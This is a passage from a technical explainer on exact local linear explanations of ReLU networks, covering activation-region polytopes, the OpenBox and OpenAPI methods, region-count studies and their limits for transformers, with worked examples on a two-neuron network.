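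$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad b = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} = 0$$

Near A, then, $g = x_1 + x_2$, which gives the correct output of 0.7. The formula holds until one of the neurons switches, so it covers every input whose features add up to more than 0 and at most 1. The whole plane has three such regions:

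| Region | Neuron with bias 0 | Neuron with bias −1 | Local linear model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $x_1 + x_2 \le 0$ | off | off | $0$ |
| $0 < x_1 + x_2 \le 1$ (contains A) | on | off | $x_1 + x_2$ |
| $x_1 + x_2 > 1$ (contains B) | on | on | $1$ |

The two neurons have four conceivable on/off patterns, but the neuron with bias −1 can never be on alone, because the sum would have to be both above 1 and at most 0.

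### Why a region is a convex polytope

The regions of $g$ have straight edges, and the same is true of any piecewise-linear network. Chu and colleagues prove that the inputs sharing an activation pattern form a convex polytope, a shape with flat sides and no dents. The proof goes through the network layer by layer:

- The total that reaches a neuron in the first hidden layer is a linear function of $x$. The neuron stays on its piece as long as this total stays within an interval, which amounts to at most two linear inequalities in $x$. A ReLU neuron needs only one.
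- Wherever these inequalities hold, the first layer's outputs are linear in $x$. The totals that reach the next layer are then linear in $x$ too, so keeping its neurons on their pieces again takes only linear inequalities.
- The same argument works for every later layer.

A network with $N$ hidden neurons therefore needs at most $2N$ linear inequalities to define a region. The inputs that satisfy one inequality all lie on one side of a flat boundary. If two inputs are on the correct side of every boundary, so is every point on the straight line between them, which makes the region convex. (The strip that contains A goes on forever, so it is a polytope only if the features have limits, as pixel values do.)

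The boundaries take up no volume, so an input chosen at random from a continuous range has zero probability of landing on one. The local formula therefore exists around almost every input.

In deeper networks, a later neuron's boundary can bend where an earlier neuron switches. Sudjianto and colleagues illustrate this with a network of two inputs and hidden layers of two and four neurons. The first hidden layer cuts the input square along its diagonals into four triangles. In the triangle where both first-layer neurons are on, the boundaries of the four later neurons are lines at different angles that cut the triangle into 11 regions. In each of the two triangles where only one is on, the later neurons depend only on that neuron, so their boundaries are parallel and make 5 regions. The triangle where both are off has a constant output and is a single region. The network therefore has 22 regions,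 out of 64 possible on/off patterns.

*REALM* (2026) starts from the same polytopes but merges them into larger groups, because the exact regions can be too small and numerous to interpret.

### What the formula adds to a gradient map

The slope of a linear function is its weight, so the row of $W$ for class $c$ is exactly the gradient of that class's logit. Simonyan's saliency maps therefore show the size of these weights, though not their signs. *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations* (2020) points out that the weights depend on the input, so one has to recompute them for each input, for example by backpropagation. The local linear model also includes the bias and the region where the weights apply.

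The bias is then the logit minus the sum of each weight times its feature. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) shows that this difference is always zero in a ReLU network whose neurons have no biases. With biases, as Sarpong and Commey note, a map based only on the gradient doesn't add up to the output. At B = (1, 1), for example, both weights are 0 and the bias is 1, so the gradient map is blank and the whole output comes from the bias.

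One can divide the bias further among the network's neurons. Each neuron contributes its own bias times the slope of the logit with respect to that bias. At B, the neuron with bias −1 contributes (−1) × (−1) = 1. *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations* breaks down the "gazelle" logit of VGG-16 in this way, layer by layer.

The local bias can carry a lot of information about the input, because it depends on which neurons are on. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) describes an experiment in which a model that used only this bias term classified more than 30% of the CIFAR-100 test images correctly. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes, so random guessing would get about 1%.

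Biases are harder to show on a heat map because they belong to neurons rather than pixels. The full-gradient method enlarges each layer's bias contributions to the size of the image and adds them to the pixel scores. According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, the practical version leaves out the biases of the fully connected layers and alters the bias maps when it enlarges them, so the result no longer matches the exact decomposition.

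The region shows how far an input can move before the weights change. At A, $x_1$ can rise by 0.3 before the sum reaches the cap. A gradient map does not show how far the input is from the nearest boundary.

### OpenBox

Chu and colleagues turned the formula into an explanation method called OpenBox. They wanted explanations to be exact, meaning mathematically equivalent to the network, and consistent, meaning similar for similar inputs. They call the activation pattern the configuration. The algorithm takes a trained network and its training data:

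1. Run the network on a training example and record the configuration.
2. If the configuration is new, calculate its local linear model and the inequalities that define its region, and store both.
3. Repeat for the remaining examples. If a later input has a configuration that is not in the store, add it then.

This avoids listing all the possible regions, most of which may never contain an input.

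An explanation then has two parts. The **decision features** for a class are that class's row of $W$. The **polytope boundary features** are the weights in the inequalities that define the region, and they explain why the input falls under this linear model rather than another. OpenBox removes the many inequalities that are redundant. At B, for instance, $x_1 + x_2 > 0$ is redundant because it follows from $x_1 + x_2 > 1$.

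Like any explanation of a single logit, one row of $W$ also gives credit to a pixel that raises every logit equally.

OpenBox takes more computation than a gradient because it calculates a formula for every neuron to find the boundaries. Suppose a network has 784 inputs, hidden layers of 256, 128 and 100 neurons, and 10 outputs. By Chu and colleagues' formulas, recording the configuration takes about 246,000 multiplications, and writing out the local model and its boundaries takes about 36.6 million. Backpropagation takes only about 246,000 to find the weights for one logit, so anyone who doesn't need the boundaries can get the decision features with far less computation.

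### OpenBox on boots, bags, coats and pullovers

Chu and colleagues ran their experiments on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of 28 × 28 pixel greyscale images of clothes and accessories. One network separated ankle boots from bags, and another separated coats from pullovers. Both had layers of 784, 8, 2 and 2 neurons, so each had only ten hidden neurons. The researchers chose simple networks because they were testing the explanations rather than aiming for record accuracy.

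The comparison of OpenBox with LIME used a sample of 600 of the 6,000 test images in each dataset, because LIME was too slow to explain them all within 24 hours.

OpenBox's local linear models gave exactly the same probabilities as the network on every image. This follows from the algebra, so this part of the experiment mainly checks the code. LIME's surrogates were somewhat inaccurate for boots and bags and very inaccurate for coats and pullovers, and some predicted probabilities below 0 or above 1. LIME's errors are the more informative result, because its surrogates were often poor even for a network with ten hidden neurons.

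To measure consistency, they compared each image's decision features with those of its nearest neighbour, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of weights point in the same direction. OpenBox scored 1 for about half of the images, and LIME scored lower throughout. OpenBox always gives identical explanations for two images in the same region, and neighbours can easily share a region when a network has so few hidden neurons. The result may therefore not carry over to large networks.

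A third test set the highest-weighted pixels of each image to zero and recorded how much the prediction changed. On both datasets, the prediction changed more when OpenBox ranked the pixels than when LIME did. The gap was larger for boots and bags, where nearly all the predicted probabilities were close to 0 or 1. Chu and colleagues explain that such flat outputs give LIME little variation to fit. Ranking pixels by weight is not ideal for this test, though, because setting a black pixel to zero has no effect, however large its weight.

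The maps for boots and bags were easy to read, with high weights on the heel and ankle of the boot. Those for coats and pullovers were cluttered. Chu and colleagues then trained networks under two constraints: no weight could be negative, and most weights had to be close to zero. The maps became much cleaner, highlighting the collar and front of coats and the shoulders of pullovers, while test accuracy barely changed:

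| Model, coats against pullovers | Test accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Logistic regression | 83.9% |
| Logistic regression, constrained | 69.8% or 79.1% |
| Network | 86.8% |
| Network, constrained | 86.7% |

The constrained logistic regression has two accuracy figures because the result depended on which garment counted as the positive class. The constraints probably hurt logistic regression more than the network because it has a single list of weights, which cannot represent evidence against the positive class if they are all non-negative, whereas the network has separate weights for each class.

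This result is useful to someone who hasn't yet trained a network but, like retraining on masked inputs, it doesn't help explain an existing one. The judgement that the maps improved also rests on how they look, so it is evidence of plausibility. Both sets of maps are faithful, because they show the exact weights.

### Recovering the weights from queries alone

OpenBox needs the network's weights, which companies usually keep secret. In *Exact and Consistent Interpretation of Piecewise Linear Models Hidden behind APIs*, Cong, Chu and colleagues (2019) showed that the class probabilities can be enough. Their method, OpenAPI, sends inputs to a model through its public interface (API) and solves for the local weights. It applies to any piecewise-linear classifier, which they say includes the usual versions of AlexNet, VGG and ResNet.

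Softmax makes this possible because the ratio of two probabilities depends only on the difference between the two logits. Within one linear region,

$$\ln \frac{P_c}{P_{c'}} = (w_c - w_{c'}) \cdot x + (b_c - b_{c'})$$

The left-hand side comes from the API, and $x$ is the user's input. With $d$ features, the unknowns are $d$ weight differences and one bias difference. Each query gives one linear equation, so $d + 1$ queries should be enough to solve for them.

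*Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) used this idea before OpenAPI. It copied logistic regression models, which have the same formula everywhere, with $d + 1$ queries each. The copies needed 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and their probabilities differed from the originals by less than one part in a billion. Copying a neural network was much harder. For a network with 20 hidden neurons and 2,225 parameters, 11,125 queries produced a copy that agreed with the original on 99.96% of test inputs. OpenAPI's task is easier because it only needs the formula for the region around one input.

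Differences between outputs give the exact slope, rather than an estimate, only when all the queries fall in the same region. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (2018) also uses this fact in its proofs. But a user who cannot see inside the network doesn't know where the region boundaries are.

With only $d + 1$ equations, there is no way to notice a mistake. Suppose that $g$ is the log-ratio of two classes and the user wants to explain A. With two features, three queries are enough to solve for the unknowns:

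| Query | Log-ratio returned |
| --- | --- |
| (0.4, 0.3), which is A | 0.7 |
| (0.4, 0.5) | 0.9 |
| (0.9, 0.3) | 1 |

The solution is $0.6x_1 + x_2 + 0.16$. It fits all three answers exactly, but the correct formula at A is $x_1 + x_2$. The solution is wrong because the query at (0.9, 0.3) was beyond the cap, in another region. Three equations with three unknowns almost always have a solution, even when the queries come from different regions.

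One more query, at (0.2, 0.3), shows the error. The API returns 0.5 but the wrong formula predicts 0.58, so no single linear formula fits all four answers. In the strip that contains A, a query can miss the error only on the line $x_1 = 0.4$, where the wrong formula agrees with the network, and a random point has zero probability of landing on that line.

Cong and colleagues prove this in general. If $d + 2$ equations from randomly chosen queries have a solution, it is the correct local formula with probability 1. OpenAPI uses this as a stopping rule:

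1. Start with a hypercube around the input that extends a distance $r = 1$ in each direction along every feature.
2. Choose $d + 1$ random points in the hypercube and query them. Together with the original input, they give $d + 2$ equations for each pair of classes.
3. If the equations for class $c$ against every other class have a solution, average the weight differences over the other classes and stop.
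4. Otherwise, halve $r$ and choose new points.

For A, three halvings reduce $r$ to 0.125. The sum of the features then stays between 0.45 and 0.95 throughout the square, so every query falls in the correct region. Halving eventually succeeds for any input that is not exactly on a boundary.

The average in step 3 gives decision features that avoid the problem with single rows of $W$, because anything that all classes share cancels out. It equals $\frac{C}{C-1}$ times the difference between the class's weights and the mean weights over all $C$ classes. Apart from that constant, this is the correction that Shrikumar's group had proposed for logits.

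OpenAPI recovers less than OpenBox does. Raising all logits equally doesn't change the probabilities, so OpenAPI finds only the differences between classes in their weights and biases. It also doesn't find the region's boundaries. However, regions are convex, so if all the queries fall in one region, every point between them does too.

### How exact was OpenAPI in practice?

Cong and colleagues tested the method on all ten classes of Fashion-MNIST and of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Their neural networks had layers of 784, 256, 128, 100 and 10 neurons, much larger than the networks in the OpenBox experiments but still small. They also tested logistic model trees, which are decision trees with a separate logistic regression at each leaf. They took the correct weights for the networks from OpenBox and those for the trees from the leaves. They explained 1,000 test images per dataset.

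The exactness test measured the distance between the recovered weights and the correct ones. The competitors used only queries too:

- The $d + 1$ method, without the extra equation.
- ZOO, which moves one feature at a time up and down by a fixed distance and calculates the slope from the two outputs.
- Two versions of LIME adapted to fit log-ratios instead of probabilities, one by ordinary linear regression and one by ridge regression, which penalises large weights.

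Each competing method used perturbation distances of $10^{-2}$, $10^{-4}$ and $10^{-8}$. OpenAPI had the smallest errors on every model and dataset. For most of the others, errors grew when the distance was either large enough to cross boundaries or extremely small. At extremely small distances, the outputs hardly differ, so the computer's limited precision obscures the differences, and the equations become nearly identical and hard to solve. Ridge regression did badly throughout, because with tiny perturbations its penalty pushed the slopes towards zero.

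A well-chosen fixed distance kept queries in the correct region nearly as reliably. At $10^{-4}$, ZOO's queries never left that region with the trees, and left it for only 0.5% of images with the Fashion-MNIST network and 1% with the MNIST network. ZOO also needs just two queries per pixel, or 1,568 per image. But its user can't tell which images are affected, or whether $10^{-4}$ is small enough for another network.

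OpenAPI averaged 6.0 and 8.6 rounds for the trees and 10.3 and 10.8 for the networks. Each round uses 785 new queries, so explaining one network prediction took about 8,100 to 8,500 queries on average.

Cong and colleagues compared OpenAPI with gradient methods in separate tests. In one, they changed up to 200 pixels per image in order of importance, and following OpenAPI's ranking had the largest effect on the predictions in most cases. In another, OpenAPI's explanations of neighbouring images were more alike than those from saliency maps, gradient times input, integrated gradients or LIME.

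These comparisons say little about gradients of logits, because the gradient methods differentiated the predicted probability. Within a linear region, the gradient of a probability is

$$\frac{\partial P_c}{\partial x} = P_c \sum_{c'} P_{c'} \,(w_c - w_{c'})$$

The probabilities vary between inputs, so this gradient varies too, even though the weights stay the same. Cong and colleagues criticise gradient methods for giving different weights to inputs in the same region. That criticism holds for probabilities but not for logits, whose gradients are constant throughout a region. Backpropagation would give the same decision features as OpenAPI, but OpenAPI has the advantage of not needing access to the network.

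### Rounded outputs

The probability-1 theorem assumes that the API returns exact probabilities. If it rounds them, the $d + 2$ equations will usually have no exact solution, even when every query is in the right region.

A more serious problem is that OpenAPI can then stop with a wrong answer. Suppose an API rounds probabilities to two decimal places and $g$ is again the log-ratio of two classes. At A, the probability is 0.668, which the API returns as 0.67. Once OpenAPI has halved $r$ enough times, every query returns 0.67. The equations are then consistent, and their solution has weights of (0, 0). The correct weights are (1, 1), but OpenAPI accepts (0, 0) because it also satisfies the extra equation.

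Larger steps reduce the effect of rounding. If $x_1$ rises by 0.1, the returned probability rises to 0.69, and the estimated slope is 0.92 instead of 1. But larger steps are also more likely to cross a boundary, so the user has to balance the two errors and gives up the guarantee. Allowing small disagreements between the equations also gives up the guarantee, because a query that barely crosses a boundary produces only a small disagreement.

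Zheng, Ye and colleagues report that researchers have proposed hiding precise confidence levels to defend against people who copy models through APIs, so companies have a reason to round the probabilities they return. An API that returns only the predicted class gives OpenAPI no log-ratios. If an API rounds an unlikely class's probability down to zero, the log-ratio for that class is infinite.

Rounding the inputs can cause the same failure. An ordinary image file stores each pixel at one of 256 levels, which are about 0.004 apart on a scale from 0 to 1. In the tenth round, $r$ is 1/512, just under half the gap between levels. If the API accepts only ordinary image files, rounding would turn every query back into the original image, and OpenAPI would again report weights of zero. This would probably happen often, because OpenAPI averaged more than ten rounds on the neural networks.

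### Many features

The number of queries grows linearly with the number of features, and the computation needed to solve the equations grows with the cube of that number. A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 features, so ten rounds would take about 1.5 million queries. Storing the equations for a single round in double precision would take about 180 gigabytes of memory.

Having many features also makes it harder to stay inside one region. A random point in the hypercube differs from the input in every feature, so it is typically about $r\sqrt{d/3}$ away. This distance is $16r$ for a Fashion-MNIST image and $224r$ for the photograph. To keep its queries as close to the photograph as to the Fashion-MNIST image, OpenAPI would need an $r$ about 14 times smaller, which would make rounding errors in the outputs matter more.

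A user can reduce the number of unknowns by changing whole superpixels instead of separate pixels. If each query draws a random amount for each superpixel and adds it to all of that superpixel's pixels, the log-ratio is still a piecewise-linear function of these amounts, and the argument for the extra equation still applies. With 50 superpixels, each round would take only 51 new queries. The score of a superpixel would be the sum of its pixels' weights, so a superpixel with large positive and large negative weights could score zero.

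## How much does an exact local formula explain?

At input B = (1, 1), both hidden neurons of the small network $g$ are on, so the diagonal of $R_1$ is (1, 1). The local linear model is then

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad b = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} = 1$$

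The formula $g = 1$ is exact throughout B's region, but it attributes none of the output to either feature, because each feature raises the output through the neuron with bias 0 and lowers it by the same amount through the neuron with bias −1.

This correctly answers the small-move question, but someone who asks why the output is 1 rather than 0 learns only that it is 1 throughout the region. The input (1.2, 0) lies in the same region as B and gets the same explanation, although setting $x_1$ to 0 would lower the output to 0 there and change nothing at B. Explaining why a decision came out as it did usually requires comparing the input with others that the network would treat differently, and these may be outside the region where the formula holds.

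### Do the boundaries fill the gap?

A defender of OpenBox can reply that its explanation includes the region's boundaries as well as the weights. At B, these boundaries reduce to the inequality $x_1 + x_2 > 1$, which gives both features equal weight and explains why the formula $g = 1$ applies to B. For a network this small, that is a good explanation.

The inequality doesn't show what happens on the other side, though. The output might fall steeply there, or its slope might hardly change. To find out, one also needs the formula for the neighbouring region, which here is $x_1 + x_2$. With both formulas, one can follow the output along the straight line from (0, 0) to B. Both weights are 1 for the first half of the line, which lies in the neighbouring region, and 0 for the second half, so they average 0.5 each. Integrated gradients, the attribution method that Sundararajan and colleagues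 proposed, computes this average. Together, the two averages account for the whole output of 1. The local formula at B gives the inputs none of this credit, because it all comes from the neighbouring region.

In a larger network, such a line crosses many regions. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, counted the regions along lines through the all-zero image and a training image of a handwritten digit, and found about as many regions as hidden neurons. The networks in the OpenAPI experiments have 484 hidden neurons, so this would mean several hundred formulas along one line. The region around a single image could also have up to 484 inequalities, each with 784 weights, before OpenBox removes the redundant ones.

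Together, the regions and their formulas describe the network completely, but they only restate it in another form, which is usually much longer.

### How large are the regions?

A ReLU network with $N$ hidden neurons has at most $2^N$ regions. Specially constructed networks can have exponentially many. For example, a sawtooth function with $2^n$ teeth needs only $3n + 4$ neurons. When Hanin and Rolnick added a little random noise to the weights and biases of such a network, most of this structure disappeared.

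With random weights, the average number of regions along a line provably grows only in proportion to the number of neurons. A neuron adds a boundary wherever its total input crosses zero, and in a typical network that doesn't happen many times along the line.

Hanin and Rolnick also give an exact formula for the distance from an input to the nearest boundary. If $z_j(x)$ is the total that reaches neuron $j$, including its bias, then

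$$\text{distance}(x) = \min_j \frac{|z_j(x)|}{\|\nabla z_j(x)\|}$$

At A = (0.4, 0.3), the totals are 0.7 and −0.3, and both gradients have length $\sqrt{2}$, so the nearest boundary is 0.3/√2 ≈ 0.21 away. At B, the nearest boundary is 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 away.

More neurons mean more boundaries, so this distance tends to shrink. In networks trained on MNIST digits, the average distance stayed between about $0.4/N$ and $1.5/N$ throughout 20 epochs (passes through the training data). For 192 neurons, that is 0.002 to 0.008. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing one pixel by one or two of its 256 grey levels moves the input about this far, which would be enough to change the formula if the move were in the right direction. Distances for individual inputs varied over many orders of magnitude.

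The same two researchers estimated the total number of regions in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019). For a network with $d$ inputs, $N$ neurons and random weights, the average is roughly at most $N^d/d!$ when there are many more neurons than inputs. With two inputs and 96 neurons, this bound is about 4,608 regions, compared with a maximum of $2^{96}$. Training such a network to memorise random labels for random points raised the number only by a small factor, even though more regions would help with that task.

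"Surprisingly few" can still be an enormous number when there are many inputs. For 35 inputs and 160 neurons, the estimate is about $10^{37}$, compared with a maximum of about $10^{48}$. If there are more inputs than neurons, as with 784 pixels and 192 neurons, the bound is $2^N$, where $N$ is the number of neurons.

For explaining decisions, it is more useful to count the regions that contain data. Chu and colleagues found 266 activation patterns out of a possible $2^{22}$ (about 4 million) on synthetic data, and 78 and 23 out of $2^{10}$ on their two Fashion-MNIST tasks. With thousands of images in so few regions, many images shared an explanation. However, the networks had only 22 hidden neurons for the synthetic data and 10 for each Fashion-MNIST task.

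### 7,423 formulas for 7,900 cases

Larger networks can split the data much more finely. Sudjianto and colleagues wrote a software toolkit, Aletheia, that finds the local linear models for a network's training data, as OpenBox does, and also checks how well the data support each one. They tried it on four datasets:

| Dataset | Features | Hidden layers | Training cases | Local models | Regions with one case or one class |
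| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simulated wave | 1 | 4 of 40 neurons | 1,600 | 64 | not reported |
| Two noisy circles | 2 | 4 of 40 neurons | 1,600 | 530 | 84.9% |
| Boston house prices | 13 | 2 of 20 neurons | about 400 | 155 | 52.9% |
| FICO credit data | 35 | 4 of 40 neurons | about 7,900 | 7,423 | 98.2% |

House prices are numbers rather than classes, so the 52.9% counts only regions with a single case.

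On the credit data, there are almost as many regions as cases. At most about 470 regions can hold more than one case, so at least 88% of the cases are alone in their region. OpenBox's guarantee of one explanation per region still holds, but for most cases that explanation covers no other case in the data. If new cases resemble the training cases, a standard estimate from the number of single-case regions suggests that about 88% or more of them would fall in a region with no training case.

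Sudjianto and colleagues also question how reliable the local models in these small regions are. The weights are faithful because they are exactly those the network uses. But a single training case is enough to check only the output at one point, not 35 separate slopes. In a region with only one class, there is also no way to test whether the local formula separates good risks from bad ones.

A network with many regions may still have few distinct explanations, because neighbouring formulas may be nearly the same. Sudjianto and colleagues applied the formula from each of the ten largest regions to all the training cases. They measured AUC, the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing. On the credit data, six of the ten formulas did poorly in their own region but well on the whole dataset. The formulas had similar weights,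 so many of the 7,423 local formulas may be variations on a single one.

On the circles dataset, by contrast, one formula had an AUC of 0.92 on the 60 cases in its own region but 0.50 on the full training set. The regions' formulas differ because the boundary between the two classes is curved, and merging them would lose information.

Users can also plot each feature's weights across regions to see whether its effect keeps the same sign. Sudjianto and colleagues omitted regions that contain only one case or one class from these plots. For the credit data, that leaves only about 134 of the 7,423 local models, so the plot doesn't show how the network treats most cases.

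### Merging regions and shrinking the network

Regions can be merged without loss only if their formulas are identical. This can happen when a whole layer is off, since the output is then constant whatever the other neurons do. But Hanin and Rolnick show that most activation patterns generally have different formulas.

Sudjianto and colleagues therefore merge regions whose formulas are merely similar:

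1. Find the centre of the training cases in each region, and link each region to its nearest neighbours.
2. Group linked regions with similar weights and biases.
3. Add groups with too few cases (fewer than 30, for example) to the nearest large group.
4. Fit a new linear or logistic regression to the training data in each group.

They can then "flatten" the result into a network with one hidden layer and one neuron per group. The merged models supply its starting weights, and further training adjusts them. Averages over 100 repetitions were:

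| Dataset and measure | Original network | Merged | Flattened | Groups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wave, squared error (lower is better) | 0.0486 | 0.0721 | 0.0839 | 10.3 |
| Circles, AUC | 0.917 | 0.872 | 0.885 | 9.4 |
| House prices, squared error | 0.0074 | 0.0079 | 0.0087 | 4.0 |
| Credit data, AUC | 0.800 | 0.805 | 0.796 | 1.6 |

On the credit data, merging often left a single group, so one logistic regression did about as well as the network. The gain of 0.005 is smaller than the usual variation between repetitions. A lender who learned this could use the logistic regression, which is easier to explain.

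However, the merged models don't explain the original network's decisions, because step 4 discards the network's weights and fits new ones to the data. The merged models no longer match the network exactly, and two models with the same AUC can still disagree about a particular applicant. Sudjianto and colleagues also calculate confidence intervals for the new weights, but these measure uncertainty about how features relate to outcomes in the data, and the original network's weights have no such uncertainty.

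Their case study on home loans shows merging at its best. They trained a network with only ten hidden neurons and 55 input variables to predict defaults. It had 62 regions, of which 14 held a single case or a single class. Merging reduced these to three groups and raised the test AUC from 0.832 to 0.839. The groups made business sense:

- A large group of mixed loans, about 85% of the cases, where credit score and loan-to-value ratio mattered most.
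- A group in which 90% of borrowers defaulted. The most important variable was whether they were already behind on payments.
- A group in which 85% did not default, where it mattered whether the loan dated from before or after the financial crisis.

The last group had only 219 cases, about 32 of them defaults, for a model with 55 variables. The model's AUC of 0.987 on these training cases may be mostly due to overfitting, so its list of important variables deserves less trust than the one for the largest group.

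### Explaining with some of the neurons

The method in *Pathwise Explanation of ReLU Neural Networks* leaves the network unchanged but explains its output using only some of the active neurons. The paper argues that the full local model mixes evidence for and against a class. In its example, a small network computes $5 - 2x_1$ near the input (1, 4). Here $x_2$ has a weight of 0 because it raises the output through one neuron and lowers it through another, as at B. Keeping only the neuron that favours the class gives $x_1$ a weight of −1 and $x_2$ a weight of 1.

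To choose the neurons, the method starts at the last hidden layer and multiplies each neuron's activation by its weights for the classes. It applies softmax to these products and keeps the neurons with the largest share for the class of interest, up to a chosen number (the width). It then works backwards in the same way for a chosen number of layers (the depth) and uses every active neuron in any earlier layers. A pixel's score is its value times its weight along the chosen paths.

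For B, this means keeping the neuron with bias 0, which contributes 2 to the output, and dropping the neuron with bias −1, which contributes −1 and creates the cap. The weights are then (1, 1), so both features get credit, but the scores add up to 2 while the output is 1. The weights at A are also (1, 1), so the explanation no longer distinguishes B, where either feature would be enough, from A, where both matter.

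The paper tested the method on the image network VGG-16, adapted to ten ImageNet classes. Insertion adds pixels in order of importance and rewards a fast rise in the network's performance, while deletion removes them and rewards a fast fall:

| Map | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient (the local weights) | 0.822 | 0.255 |
| Gradient times input | 0.883 | 0.215 |
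| Integrated gradients | 0.926 | 0.176 |
| Integrated gradients with blur | 0.924 | 0.168 |
| Pathwise explanation | 0.936 | 0.179 |

The first two maps use the exact local weights, yet they had the two lowest insertion scores of the seven methods compared. This can happen because the weights are exact only until an input crosses a boundary, and the tests make large changes to the image. Pathwise explanation did better than both maps on both tests, but two other methods beat it on deletion.

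Its maps also depend on the chosen width and depth. With few layers, adding neurons made the maps worse. Different paths can highlight different parts of an image, such as a fox's eyes or its ears. The network classified one photograph of a mantis as a prison, and the path for "prison" highlighted a background resembling bars. These examples suggest possible reasons for a decision, but someone would have to alter the background to confirm that it caused the mistake.

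### Regions near the data during training

Training moves the boundaries, so the amount of training affects how many inputs share an explanation. Zhu, Lin and Tang (2020), in *Bounding the Number of Linear Regions in Local Area for Neural Networks*, calculated upper limits on the number of regions around individual images of the digits 0 and 4, shrunk to 6 × 6 pixels. These limits fell and then rose over 20 epochs of training. Hanin and Rolnick had seen the same pattern in their networks.

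Much longer training may have a different effect. *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why* (2024) reports that late in training, regions become much denser near the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes, than elsewhere, which it calls region migration. If this is common, an input far from the decision boundary would share its formula with more of its neighbours, and a borderline input with fewer. Borderline cases are often the ones people most want explained, such as a loan application that the bank only just rejected.

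*Affine Geometry of Gaussian ReLU Networks via Conditional Kac-Rice Formulas* (2026) counts how often neurons switch on or off along line segments between held-out examples. A formula predicts these counts accurately before training. Training changes the counts, and the change depends strongly on whether a segment stays within one class, joins two classes or leaves the data. The network's average region size is therefore a poor guide to how far from its input a particular explanation holds. Calculating the distance from that input to the nearest region boundary is safer.

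A designer can also influence the boundaries directly. *Region Seeding via Pre-Activation Regularization* (2026) proves that moving the surfaces where neurons switch closer to the data increases the number of regions there, and suggests training networks to divide the space around the data more finely. Finer divisions may help a network fit complicated functions, but fewer inputs would share each explanation.

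In a larger region, more inputs may share one exact formula, but that formula may give their features almost no credit, as at B. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* reports that networks that lose regions near the data late in training tend to become nearly piecewise constant. It also proves a bound on how much a network's output can vary near the data, based on a measure of how densely region boundaries lie there. Where the output is nearly constant, the local weights are close to zero and the bias supplies almost the whole output.

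## Do these methods carry over to transformers and language models?

Language models such as Llama and Qwen are transformers, which don't have the linear regions that OpenBox and OpenAPI rely on. Perturbation methods only compare outputs, so they still work on transformers, but the user has to decide what text to remove and what to measure.

A language model splits text into tokens and turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers. The embeddings pass through a stack of layers, and the model uses the result to predict the next token. Three parts of these layers are not piecewise linear.

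The first is attention, which mixes information between tokens. The new value at position $i$ is a weighted sum over the tokens $j$:

$$\text{out}_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\, W_V x_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{(W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j)}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

The attention weights $a_{ij}$ depend on the same embeddings that they multiply, so the output contains products of inputs, and the softmax adds exponentials.

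Normalisation layers divide each embedding by a measure of its own size, such as the square root of its average squared entry, so the divisor changes when the embedding does.

The neurons also use smooth activation functions. Swish is $z\,\sigma(z)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Swish looks like a ReLU with a rounded corner, and GELU has a similar shape. SwiGLU, which Llama 3 uses, multiplies the Swish of one weighted sum by another weighted sum.

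All these operations have slopes that change continuously with the input, so in general no neighbourhood is small enough for the formula to be exactly linear. OpenAPI's queries would never quite fit one linear formula, so it would keep halving its hypercube until the difference was too small for the computer's limited precision to represent.

### Products of ReLU layers

Villani and McBurney (2023), in *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks*, extend the local linear model to graph and tensor networks with ReLU activations. They also consider layers that multiply the outputs of two ReLU layers entry by entry. Within one activation pattern, such a layer computes

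$$D_1(Wx + b) \odot D_2(Vx + c)$$

where $D_1$ and $D_2$ record which neurons are on and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. (The formula printed in the paper omits $V$ and keeps the biases of neurons that are off.) This is a product of two linear functions, so it is quadratic. For example, $\text{ReLU}(x_1) \cdot \text{ReLU}(x_2)$ equals $x_1 x_2$ when both features are positive, and its slopes are $x_2$ and $x_1$. The formula is still exact, but no fixed list of weights holds across the region.

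The result requires ReLU activations, so it doesn't cover softmax attention, normalisation, GELU or SwiGLU. Villani and McBurney give the LSTM, an older text network, as an example of such products, but the result doesn't cover the standard LSTM either, because its gates are smooth.

They also use local linear models to calculate Shapley values. If every altered input stays in the original input's region, the shortcut for linear models applies, and each feature's score is its weight times its change in value. They acknowledge that masking will usually move the input to another region. For the small network $g$ at B = (1, 1), with 0 as the replacement value, the shortcut would give scores of (0, 0) instead of (0.5, 0.5). Their general formula works across regions, but it still sums over all subsets of the features.

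### Holding the non-linear parts fixed

Golden (2025), in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, obtains a linear formula for a transformer by treating its non-linear parts as constants. Every operation in many open models has the form $A(x)\,x$, where the multiplier $A(x)$ depends on the input. The method works as follows:

1. Run the model on a text and record its attention weights, normalisation factors and gate values (such as $\sigma(z)$ in Swish).
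2. Hold these numbers fixed, so that only linear operations remain.
3. Compute the gradient of the output through this frozen version. This gives one matrix $J_i^+$ for each input token.

If the model's linear layers have no biases, the output embedding, from which the model predicts the next token, is then

$$y = \sum_i J_i^+ x_i$$

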